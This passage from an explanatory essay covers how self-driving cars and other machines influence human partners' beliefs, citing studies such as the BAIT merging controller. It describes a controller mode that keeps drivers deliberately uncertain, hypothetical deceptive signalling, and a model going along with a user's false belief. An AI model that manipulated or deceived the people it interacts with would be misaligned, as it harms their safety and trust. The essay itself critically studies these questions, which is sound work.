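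A model that predicts behaviour better may not solve this problem, because it could get better at predicting actions that already make the reward clear while getting worse at inferring the reward from ambiguous ones. Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may be better if people find them easier to teach.

### Fitting in, being predictable or changing her expectation

The two-lane road from before shows how the possible responses differ. A woman takes lane 2 80% of the time, and her partner is now a self-driving car. Either she has no taste for either lane and thinks the car will take lane 1 85% of the time, or she prefers lane 2 by 1.39 and has no idea what the car will do. The car can take lane 1 to fit in with her. It can take lane 2 every time and wait for her to learn this, or signal lane 2 in advance. Suppose that when she sees the signal, she gives a 90% chance that the car will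 take lane 2. The table shows how often they collide:

| What the car does | First trip, if she expects it in lane 1 | First trip, if she prefers lane 2 | Later, if she expected it in lane 1 | Later, if she prefers lane 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lane 1 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 3% |
| Takes lane 2 without signalling | 80% | 80% | 12% | 35% |
| Signals lane 2 and takes it | 17% | 45% | 12% | 35% |

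("Later" means once she is certain which lane the car will take.)

Fitting in with her works on the first trip whatever the reason for her behaviour, because the car only has to predict what she will do. Fitting in also makes her belief about this car true. But she may then expect other cars to use lane 1 as well, and the car can't fit in with her if its passenger has to turn off from lane 2.

Signalling works much better if she chose lane 2 because of a wrong belief than if she prefers that lane. If she prefers it, she may believe the signal completely and still take lane 2 about a third of the time. A car that treats this as a misunderstanding may signal more and more insistently, even though she understood the first time.

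A predictable car has the advantage of not needing information about what the person believes. But she has to learn from experience how it behaves, and here that means colliding on most of the early trips. People need less experience with the agents that Yu and colleagues trained with a bonus, because those agents' moves are easier to interpret from the start.

Adapting to a person's false belief about the world is usually a worse idea, because the machine can't make that belief true. *BASIS* (2026), an evaluation of language models, describes a user who thinks that sesame paste is a soup base to dissolve in water. A weaker model, InternLM, gave advice that assumed this was correct, while GPT-5's response identified and addressed the mistake. Advice based on a false belief may even strengthen it if the advice seems to work at first. Correcting a player's key presses in Lunar Lander has a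 similar drawback, since a player who lands safely with help may never learn how the spacecraft really moves.

### Keeping other drivers uncertain

On the two-lane road, both drivers want to avoid a collision. Drivers merging into the same lane often have conflicting interests, because each wants the other to give way. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, say that a robot influences a person if it changes her behaviour in a way that improves the robot's performance. For example, a self-driving car may edge into her lane so she slows down. Most methods assume that she will always react the same way, but after several such merges she may speed up to block the car. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, a method that planned for such changes maintained its influence better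 than earlier methods.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller estimates how strongly she expects the car to give way, and how much she currently cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision. In its trust mode, the car moves predictably and signals that it is willing to give way. In its influence mode, it keeps her uncertain about whether it will give way, with a slight bias towards making her think it won't. An adaptive version switches to influence mode when fewer than three of the last five merges succeeded or when she seems fairly sure that the car will give way.

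The researchers tested BAIT on simulated drivers and on 30 real people, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a driving simulator. Each person met each version of the car 20 times. They also demonstrated the adaptive version on a real vehicle with a human driver in the other car, but they don't report statistics for that test. The people in the simulator gave these median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

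| | Trust mode | Adaptive version | Influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |

When the car was in trust mode, people increasingly pressed ahead instead of letting it merge. The adaptive version reduced this about as much as influence mode did, and people trusted it more than influence mode. But they trusted it less than trust mode and found it harder to anticipate.

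Mun and colleagues conclude that people exploit predictable cars. But the car in trust mode was also willing to give way, and drivers may have exploited only that willingness. A car that always insisted on merging would be predictable without giving way, but the researchers tried such a car only on simulated drivers. Those drivers pressed ahead as much as they did against the car in trust mode. However, the researchers had programmed them to become aggressive whenever they had been fairly certain about the car for several steps, even if they were certain it wouldn't give way. The simulation can't show how real drivers would react.

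We also don't know how accurately BAIT estimated what real drivers believed. The researchers had no direct measure of these beliefs, so they compared BAIT's estimates with others they calculated from the same driving records using similar assumptions.

### When changing a belief becomes manipulation

A driver who expects the car to give way in trust mode is largely right. When BAIT switches to influence mode, it gives her less reason to be sure what the car will do, rather than correcting a false partner model. A car that was going to merge anyway could correct a false model by signalling early enough for her to respond.

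Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence covers both cases, because it doesn't require her beliefs to become more accurate or her own results to improve. They warn that uncontrolled influence can harm people, for instance by making drivers more aggressive.

The most important question is whether the machine makes the person's beliefs more accurate. A car that signals lane 2 and then takes it informs her, even if it chose lane 2 for its own passenger's benefit. If it signals lane 2 to clear her out of the way and then takes lane 1, it deceives her. True information can also mislead her. A car that signals when it is about to insist, but never when it is about to give way, could make her think it nearly always insists.

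Good intentions aren't enough to justify deceiving someone. A person may tell a friend who is always late that the six o'clock train leaves at ten to six. The friend catches the train, as he wanted, but only because he believes something false. The trick stops working once he finds out, and he may then ignore an honest warning about an earlier train. A machine has less excuse for such tricks, because it may also be wrong about what the person wants.

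A useful test is whether the method would still work if the machine explained it. The friend's false timetable fails this test. An honest signal passes, since knowing why the car signals gives another driver no reason to ignore it. But deliberate unpredictability may pass too, because a driver who knows that a car varies its behaviour to make her cautious still can't predict it. Her caution comes from a real risk, so the car is closer to threatening her than deceiving her. Tennis players accept this from an opponent who varies her serves, but unlike most drivers, they have agreed to compete.
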